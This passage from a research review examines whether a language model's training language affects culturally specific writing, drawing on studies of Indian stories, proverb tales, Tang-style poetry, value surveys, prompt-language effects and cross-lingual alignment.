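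The researchers converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning and measured its similarity to the unaided texts on the same task, on a scale where 1 means identical. Texts written with GPT-4o averaged 0.559 and those written with Sarvam-M averaged 0.575. The difference of 0.016 had a *p*-value of 0.028 in a mixed-effects model. This analysis accounted for differences between the four tasks but apparently not for each person having written four texts, so the result is probably less certain than the *p*-value suggests.

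Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian 92% of the time, and included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. But it usually suggested Diwali as a festival, where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose to write about India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, which is how Americans celebrate theirs.

The researchers then told Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian user. All its first suggestions were now Indian, but the similarity score hardly changed (0.578). The prose still contained phrases such as "spices that tell a story", which sound like a menu for tourists. DeepSeek's Hong Kong slogan for China Life had the same weakness.

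This experiment compares only two writing assistants, which differ in size, developer and much else. To isolate the effect of the Indian training, the researchers would also have needed suggestions from the Mistral model that Sarvam-M is based on. The quoted suggestions are also all in English, so they would not show any improvement in Sarvam-M's Hindi prose.

### Knowing the facts and using them in a story

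In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) looked directly for cultural mistakes. They had six models write 540 stories, in English and thirteen Indian languages, about visits to markets, family traditions and similar subjects. Each story was set in a place its reader knew well, and the readers, 108 people from 71 parts of India, marked everything that seemed wrong.

They found mistakes in 88% of the stories, with an average of 5.4 per story. Some stories described filter coffee as a staple of every southern Indian household. Others showed a guest in jewellery that only a bride or groom wears, or chicken on sale beside the Golden Temple in Amritsar, where meat would offend visitors.

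These examples come from a preliminary round, in which 24 people read English stories by GPT-4 and helped define the types of mistake. One participant said of the overuse of well-known cultural symbols, "I would say the writer is not from India".

Stories in Indian languages had more mistakes than those in English, with roughly four times as many in the languages with the least text online. Most of the additional mistakes were in spelling, grammar and word choice. Mistakes about customs and objects were less common in those languages, at 0.4 per story compared with 0.8 in English, probably because the stories mentioned fewer culturally specific things.

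Bhagat and colleagues then turned the mistakes into 1,683 questions and put them to the same models. This table compares the stories with the answers:

| Model | Mistakes per story | Cultural items per story | Items misrepresented | How relatable (1–5) | Correct answers, English | Correct answers, Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 | 86.3% | 74.1% |
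| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 | 82.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 | 79.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 | 72.0% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 | 72.2% | 57.6% |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 | 69.4% | 41.0% |

When asked about facts they had got wrong in their own stories, the models answered correctly about 76% of the time in English and 60% in Indian languages. A question is easier because it points to the detail that matters. A model writing a story gets no such hint that, for example, a dish does not belong at a wedding.

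Knowledge still seems to help. Across the six models, accuracy in Indian languages correlates at about 0.86 with how relatable readers found the stories, although better models may do better at both. Stories set in small towns also had more mistakes than those set in big cities, and the increase was largest for cultural and factual mistakes. Bhagat and colleagues suggest models have learned less about lesser-known places.

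Counting mistakes is not enough to judge the stories. Llama made the fewest per story but also mentioned the fewest cultural items, so its stories were often safe and generic. Counting cultural items is not enough either, since Aya mentioned many and got more than a tenth of them wrong.

None of the six models was built specifically for India, so the study can't show whether more Indian training text would help. Its most relevant finding is the gap between what the models know and how they write. Aya, which its developers designed to be multilingual and multicultural, did worst on most measures, so designing a model that way doesn't guarantee better stories.

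### Do different models tell the same story?

If the choice of model matters most, different models should write noticeably different stories from the same prompt. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (Alshaalan, Albaker et al., 2026) compared four small models from different developers: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The models wrote about 13,000 stories of 120 to 200 words, based on proverbs in fifteen languages, though not Chinese. The researchers sometimes replaced a proverb with its counterpart in another language.

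Alshaalan and colleagues converted the stories into numerical representations of their meaning and compared them. Similarity between models ranged from 0.78 to 0.88. Phi's and Qwen's stories were about as similar to each other (0.88) as Llama's stories were to those it wrote from translated proverbs (0.87). The researchers conclude that the models share an abstract understanding of the proverbs that outweighs differences in design and language.

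The details of the stories changed more than their morals. For "Ignorance is bliss", the English proverb led to a story about a technology entrepreneur who finds hidden risks in her AI system. The Portuguese version led to one about an artist who learns woodblock printing from his grandmother. The setting changed too, but to Tokyo rather than a Portuguese-speaking country.

This is weak evidence against either a language effect or a model effect on style. Two stories with the same moral will have similar meanings however differently they are written. On a measure of meaning, 西雅图夜未眠 and 緣份的天空, two Chinese titles for *Sleepless in Seattle*, might differ greatly just because only one mentions Seattle. The main prompt also asked for "culturally neutral" stories. When the researchers dropped that instruction, the stories varied more, but the pattern of similarities between models stayed much the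 same. No human readers judged whether any story seemed Arab, Portuguese or Japanese.

### Chinese poems and fiction

Classical Chinese poetry is a stricter test of form. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry Generation*, Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025) had six fairly small models write 15,000 poems in the style of the Tang dynasty (618–907). Four of the models were Chinese, and the others were Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. The models first rated one another's poems. Two scholars of classical poetry then rated fifty poems by each of the three highest-rated models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

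The scholars rated Qwen, a Chinese-oriented model, clearly highest, with an average of 4.53 out of 5. DeepSeek, also Chinese-oriented, averaged 3.72, about the same as the English-oriented Gemma's 3.76. One would expect this pattern if the particular model mattered most.

The separate ratings give more support to a language effect. Gemma scored well on keeping to the theme (4.56) but badly on the rules of rhyme and tone (1.72, compared with Qwen's 4.46). It also sometimes put English words into its verses. A model can learn what Tang poems are about from translations and commentary, but it has to learn their sound patterns from Chinese. The same may be true of rhyming slogans.

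Even the Chinese models missed some associations that depend on sound. In classical poetry, willows suggest the sadness of parting, partly because 柳 ("willow") sounds like 留 ("stay"). None of the six models reliably made that connection in its poems. Word choice did not consistently follow training language. Qwen and DeepSeek tended to use expansive expressions such as 万里 ("ten thousand miles"), while the Chinese model Baichuan, like Gemma and Mistral, tended to use words about loneliness and parting.

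The judge models' ratings did not reflect how often Gemma broke the rules. Across all 150 poems, their ratings for rhyme and tone correlated at only about 0.2 with the scholars'. Their ratings also determined which three models' poems the scholars read, so no human read the poems by the other two Chinese models, and one of those models might have done better than its automatic ratings suggested.

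Comparisons on modern fiction are larger but rely less on human judgement. *WebNovelBench* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2025) ranked 24 models on how well they turned synopses of Chinese web novels into stories, as scored by an AI judge. The choice of AI judge can greatly affect the results. *HoWToBench* (2026) reports that, of five AI judges of writing, DeepSeek-V3 agreed best with human experts, while GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 agreed very poorly. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that AI judges strongly preferred AI-written stories to human ones, although people found the two largely indistinguishable in quality.

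Chinese training does not guarantee a good grasp of Chinese storytelling. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT and six Chinese models to identify standard plot elements in web novels, such as the "golden finger", an extraordinary power or object that the hero acquires. The best two, Qwen3 and ByteDance's Doubao, were right only 36.4% of the time. However, the passages contained only ten such elements, and recognising a critic's categories is a different skill from telling a story.

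There seems to be no similar comparison of stories in Cantonese. Wang and colleagues note that there are still few tests of Cantonese, and the recent ones they list mostly measure reasoning. A story would be a good test because it could require narration in Written Chinese and dialogue in written Cantonese. Hong Kong readers could then judge whether a model switched between the two in the right places, which is hard to tell from a title of four or five characters.

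## Why might training language leave little trace in what models write?

Training on extra Hong Kong or Japanese text usually improved models' knowledge of those places, but comparisons of titles, slogans and stories have not shown a clear effect of the main training language. The comparisons may have been too small to detect one. If the effect really is small, there are at least four possible explanations, and several could be true at once. Developers may train their models on much the same text, post-training may override what a model learned earlier, the prompt may matter more than the training data, or models may come to treat different languages as interchangeable.

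### Do developers train on much the same text?

American and Chinese companies collect text from the same web, so their models may learn much the same writing habits whatever their main training language. Training on text written by other models would make them more alike. DeepSeek, for example, used an earlier model's answers in post-training, and chatbots' prose ends up on web pages that later models learn from.

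In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests of the kind real users make, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. If training language had a strong influence on writing, DeepSeek's answers should have been noticeably closer to Qwen's than to GPT-4o's.

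Some answers even shared phrases. When describing a range of phone cases, a task close to writing slogans, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". For each request, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models on average.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity between models' answers is less remarkable than it looks. The original study compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how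 the researchers identified the ideas. Much of the similarity between models may therefore come from answering the same request.

There was also no human baseline. When asked for a metaphor involving time, the models in the original study mentioned a river in about 90% of their answers. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and they might do so as often as the models did.

These criticisms do not explain why DeepSeek was about as close to GPT-4o as to Qwen. All the requests were in English, which is a bigger problem for judging the effect of training language, because two models that write nearly the same English product description could still write very different Chinese slogans.

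Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and model-written text only as possible causes of the similarity, and similar post-training could have produced it too. Shared data also cannot explain why some models write so much better than others. Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B were presumably trained on much the same text, yet only the larger one clearly changed its film titles between regions.

Repeating the study with requests for Hong Kong and mainland slogans in Chinese would help test this explanation. If DeepSeek's slogans were much closer to Qwen's than to GPT's, the explanation would be much less plausible. To test the cause directly, researchers would have to train two models on separate collections of text, with no model-written pages in either. If those models still wrote alike, shared data could not be the reason.

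### Does post-training override earlier learning?

Pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of writing, from legal contracts to forum jokes. Post-training then rewards a much narrower range, the clear and polite prose of an assistant. If American and Chinese companies reward similar answers, their models could write alike even if they were pretrained on different text. Something similar happened with cultural knowledge in CantoneseLLM v2, where later training erased most of the smaller version's gains.

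Surveys of values provide more indirect evidence. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave six models a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared national cultures on six dimensions, including individualism and power distance (the acceptance of unequal power). The questionnaire includes questions about how important job security is and how often people are afraid to contradict their boss.

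Each model completed the questionnaire twenty times in each of six conditions. The prompt was in English or simplified Chinese and told the model to answer as an average person, an average American or an average Chinese person. Luther and Brown then added up the model's distances from the human results on all six dimensions. They counted a total of up to 90 as strong alignment with a country and up to 120 as soft alignment.

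These are the distances for five of the models, with the distance from the United States first and the distance from China second:

| Model | English, no nationality | Chinese, no nationality | Chinese, as a Chinese person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 / 299 | 120 / 234 | 63 / 243 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76 / 245 | 145 / 196 | 102 / 222 |
| GPT-5 | 77 / 223 | 99 / 213 | 182 / 149 |
| GPT-4o | 87 / 216 | 137 / 186 | 137 / 122 |
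| GPT-4.1 | 155 / 240 | 183 / 89 | 176 / 93 |

Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in every condition. DeepSeek-V3 was closest of all when the researchers told it, in Chinese, to answer as an average person from China. GPT-5 was also close to the United States in both languages. It moved nearer to China when the prompt gave it a Chinese identity, but not enough to count as aligned. GPT-4.1 came close to China as soon as the prompt was in Chinese. GPT-4o reached a soft alignment with China when the researchers told it, in English, to answer as a Chinese person.

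A model's country of origin therefore predicted its answers poorly. The large differences among OpenAI's models could come from post-training, but Luther and Brown tested only finished assistants, so they could not tell which training stage caused them. DeepSeek may also have learned American attitudes from English text in pretraining.

The measurements are also crude. Twenty runs of one model can't be treated like twenty people, and DeepSeek-V3 got the same score for uncertainty avoidance in all six conditions. The sixth model, GPT-4, scored closer to China than to the United States when the prompt was in English and gave no nationality, which none of these explanations would predict.

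#### Do debate statements give a different answer?

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that models reflect the values of the countries where they were developed. They took statements from Kialo, a debating website, and asked models to consider the arguments and then agree or disagree. They scored the answers from −2 to +2 on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B answered in English, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B answered in Chinese. For instance, the American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

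However, this comparison included only statements on which the two groups had answered differently, which makes the groups look further apart than they are. When Negru and colleagues used all the relevant statements, Qwen still fitted the human results for China, but DeepSeek looked more like the American models on power distance and had the highest score for indulgence.

In the published averages, GPT and Llama differ from each other on all six dimensions by more than the American average differs from the Chinese average. On power distance, for example, GPT scored −0.10 and Llama −0.52, while the American average was −0.31 and the Chinese average −0.24. This suggests that the particular model matters more than the country.

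Negru and colleagues suspect that the differences in values come from post-training, because they doubt that developers deliberately manipulate web data on a large scale. They did not test this explanation, and a developer could change a model's values unintentionally by collecting more pages in one language.

Values are also different from style, so a model's opinion of unpaid internships is a poor guide to whether it would translate a film title literally. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 kept giving American-sounding survey answers, but their successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, adapted its film titles to Hong Kong and the mainland better than any other model. A model can evidently change its style on request even if the values expressed by its family of models are hard to change.

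Testing base models would better show whether post-training hides an effect on style. Base models often can't follow instructions, but they can continue a list, so researchers could give them real English film titles paired with their mainland Chinese titles and have them complete the next pair. If Chinese-oriented base models did no better than English-oriented ones, there would have been no advantage for post-training to hide.

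### Does the prompt matter more than the training data?

A large model has probably read enough Chinese to imitate several styles, so it might need only a clear request. The eighteen models probably got requests that described each style.

#### The language of instructions, source text and answers

In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined which language in a prompt matters: that of the instructions, the source text or the requested answer. For example, a user might give instructions in Spanish about an English email and ask for the answer in Chinese. The researchers tested all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese in these roles. They gave 20 models 2,430 short tasks each, such as recognising sarcasm or finding the final time of a rescheduled meeting. An answer succeeded only if its meaning, language and format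 were all correct.

The researchers then fitted a regression:

success = *instruction language* + *content language* + *response language* + *model* + *item*

These are the estimated changes in the success rate compared with English, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Role | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.1 (−0.5 to 2.6) | −0.7 (−2.6 to 1.2) |
| Source text | 2.9 (1.1 to 4.7) | 2.1 (−0.3 to 4.4) |
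| Answer | −10.8 (−14.7 to −7.0) | −11.3 (−15.3 to −7.3) |

The language a model has to write in matters much more than the language it has to read. This fits the translation results for Hong Kong, where models were much better at translating Cantonese into Mandarin than Mandarin into Cantonese.

However, the regression doesn't show that the prompt matters more than the training data. The *model* term includes any overall advantage that training gives a model, and the differences between models were larger than those between languages. Success rates ranged from 53.7% for Llama-3.1-8B to 84.0% for Qwen3-Max. An analyst could look for a language effect in the existing data by adding a term for Chinese-oriented models answering in Chinese, since the study included DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, all developed in China.

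The tasks also had little to do with style. Under the study's rules, a Chinese answer containing "Room 327" failed because "Room" is English. Real Hong Kong slogans often include English words, and many would fail for the same reason.

#### Malaysian questions in three languages

*MyCulture* (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025) tests knowledge of Malaysian food, customs, religion and other subjects. It kept the questions in Malay but gave the instructions in Malay, English or Chinese. Surprisingly, DeepSeek-V3 did worst with Malay instructions, answering 37.2% of questions correctly, compared with 40.8% with English instructions and 39.3% with Chinese ones. Even MaLLaM Small, a model built for Malaysia, did worst with Malay instructions, scoring 19.5%, compared with 23.5% with English and 25.6% with Chinese.

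Not every model followed this pattern. GPT-4o's scores stayed within about one point of each other, and the smaller version of SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asia, did much better in Malay (22.4%) than in English (8.1%).

Hew and colleagues suggest that models learned about Malaysia mainly through English and Chinese text. But the answer format may also have lowered scores. The questions required a model to select, order or match several items, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. When the researchers made MaLLaM Small use a fixed output structure, its score almost doubled to 38.3%, about the same as GPT-4o's without one. English and Chinese instructions may have helped the models format their answers correctly rather than recall more about Malaysia.

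#### Does an explicit request do more?

Luther and Brown's results suggest that naming the desired culture in a prompt can bring models' answers closer to that culture than changing the prompt's language does. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese reduced the six models' total distance from the Chinese survey results by 15%. Keeping the prompt in English but telling the models to answer as an average Chinese person reduced it by 30%.

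Changing a prompt's wording can also make writing more varied, though not necessarily more inventive. Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models for metaphors, with and without an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The instruction made the answers much more varied by numerical measures of meaning. But the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and the change was not statistically significant. Changing the prompts for Hong Kong slogans may likewise increase variety without adding many new ideas.

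For recognising Hong Kong and mainland style, the prompt's script and examples usually mattered less than the choice of model, but the descriptions of the styles could matter more. Researchers could easily test this by asking for a "Hong Kong title" or a "mainland title" with no further explanation. If Chinese-oriented models then scored much higher than the others, the descriptions had probably been hiding what the models learned in training. If the scores hardly changed, this explanation would be much less convincing.

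### Can aligning languages erase cultural differences?

Developers want a model to use what it learned in one language when it answers in another. For example, a model that learned a fact about the human body from English text should be able to give it in Chinese. One way to do this is to make the model's internal representations of a sentence and its translation similar, which researchers call cross-lingual alignment. But some answers should depend on the language, since a Greek speaker who asks for the emergency number probably does not want the American one.

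Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, measured both sides of this trade-off in Google's Gemma 3 12B, using six languages including Chinese. They defined two quantities:

- Transfer is the change in accuracy on general academic questions, whose answers should be the same in every language.
- Localisation is the change in accuracy on questions about everyday life in particular countries. The researchers removed phrases such as "in Greece", so the language of the question was the only clue to the country.

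A method with positive transfer and negative localisation makes a model better at general knowledge but worse at giving local answers. Han and colleagues call this loss "cultural erasure".

On average, each of the four alignment methods tested raised accuracy on academic questions and lowered it on cultural ones. Training a model to prefer answers in the language of the question lowered cultural accuracy the most, by 3.4 percentage points, and raised academic accuracy by 1.9. Directly rewarding similar representations for translations raised academic accuracy the most, by 2.3 points. Ordinary training on translated instructions raised it by 0.9 points and lowered cultural accuracy the least.

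Three of the methods trained the model on about 6,000 English exchanges that the researchers had machine-translated into the other languages. Some of the loss may have come from English-language assumptions in those exchanges, as may have happened with the Indian models. The fourth method involved no training, only pushing the model's hidden states towards those for English as it answered, and it also reduced cultural accuracy. That is better evidence that making languages more alike inside a model can itself be harmful.

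#### How did the researchers restore local answers?

The remedy, called surgical steering, also changes the hidden states without retraining the model. To find a "local" direction, Han and colleagues compared the model's hidden states for questions that named the country and for the same questions without the name. The average difference is a list of numbers that they can add back later:

new hidden state = old hidden state + 2 × average difference

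They found an "English" direction in the same way, by comparing questions in English with their translations. Adding the English direction worked best at layer 20 of the model's 48, and adding the local direction at layer 28. Adding both at those layers gave a better balance than adding either alone.

For the model trained on translated instructions, adding the local direction at a middle layer raised cultural accuracy from 46.9% to 48.1%, so the model had evidently kept some local knowledge that it wasn't using. This steering recovered less in the models with the strongest alignment. Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural detail was permanently lost, but the method may have failed to recover detail that was still there.

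These were multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether alignment makes writing less local. At least the difference between Hong Kong and mainland style remains in Qwen3-8B, since the classifiers for titles and slogans could detect it in the model's hidden states.

#### Does better multilingual ability bring cultural alignment?

Alignment between languages can improve a model's multilingual scores, so those scores may not be a good guide to how well it reflects local culture. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested three Gemma 2 models and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine the opinions of a group of survey respondents on subjects such as religion and work, then compared the share in favour with results from the World Values Survey. They avoided Hofstede's formulas because they doubted that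 dimensions designed for people also apply to models.

They used a mixed-effects model to test how this cultural alignment related to each language model's multilingual ability, separately for each family and language. Gemma models with better multilingual ability had closer cultural alignment in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English. The relationship was not statistically significant in Danish or Portuguese and was negative in Dutch (coefficient −0.19).

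The researchers repeated questions to measure consistency, or how similar a model's opinions were each time. Consistency was a stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62, so some apparent cultural misalignment may be noise. With only three models per family, the differences between Gemma and OpenAI may also reflect one or two unusual models.

The study shows that a model's general multilingual ability can improve without bringing it closer to a particular country's values. It did not examine the models' internal workings, so it can't show that alignment between languages caused OpenAI's poor results. It also did not include Chinese, and values are again only a loose proxy for style.

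### Which explanations fit Cantonese?

Post-training is the explanation with the most direct support, but that support, from CantoneseLLM v2, is limited to multiple-choice tests. Nobody seems to have compared how well the model wrote in a Hong Kong style before and after post-training.

Different companies' models plausibly share much of their Cantonese training data, because Cantonese text is scarce and developers who depend on public web pages have much the same small collection to draw on. SenseTime is a partial exception, since it recorded its own employees speaking Cantonese. No one has yet published a test of whether different companies' models write similar Cantonese slogans.

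The effect of the prompt is also largely untested in Cantonese. Zhan and colleagues used only English, Spanish and Chinese. A Hong Kong version of their experiment would give instructions in English, Written Chinese or written Cantonese, and separately vary which of the three the answer should be in. It should allow mixed language where a Hong Kong copywriter would use it.

Aligning languages could especially harm Cantonese, because so many of its sentences have close equivalents in Written Chinese. A model that treats the two as interchangeable might understand a Cantonese slogan but still write its own in Written Chinese. This should affect slogans more than film titles, which often contain no distinctively Cantonese words. Most models adapted titles better than slogans, but this is weak support because slogans may be harder for other reasons. A better test would be to align Cantonese and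 Written Chinese in an existing model and measure whether its Hong Kong slogans became more like its mainland ones.

For Cantonese, a simpler explanation is that most models may never have read enough Hong Kong slogans to learn much from them. The other four explanations all assume that a model learned something about Hong Kong writing that other influences then matched, hid or removed. If models have read too few slogans, adding more to pretraining would help, but not much if post-training then removed what the model had learned.
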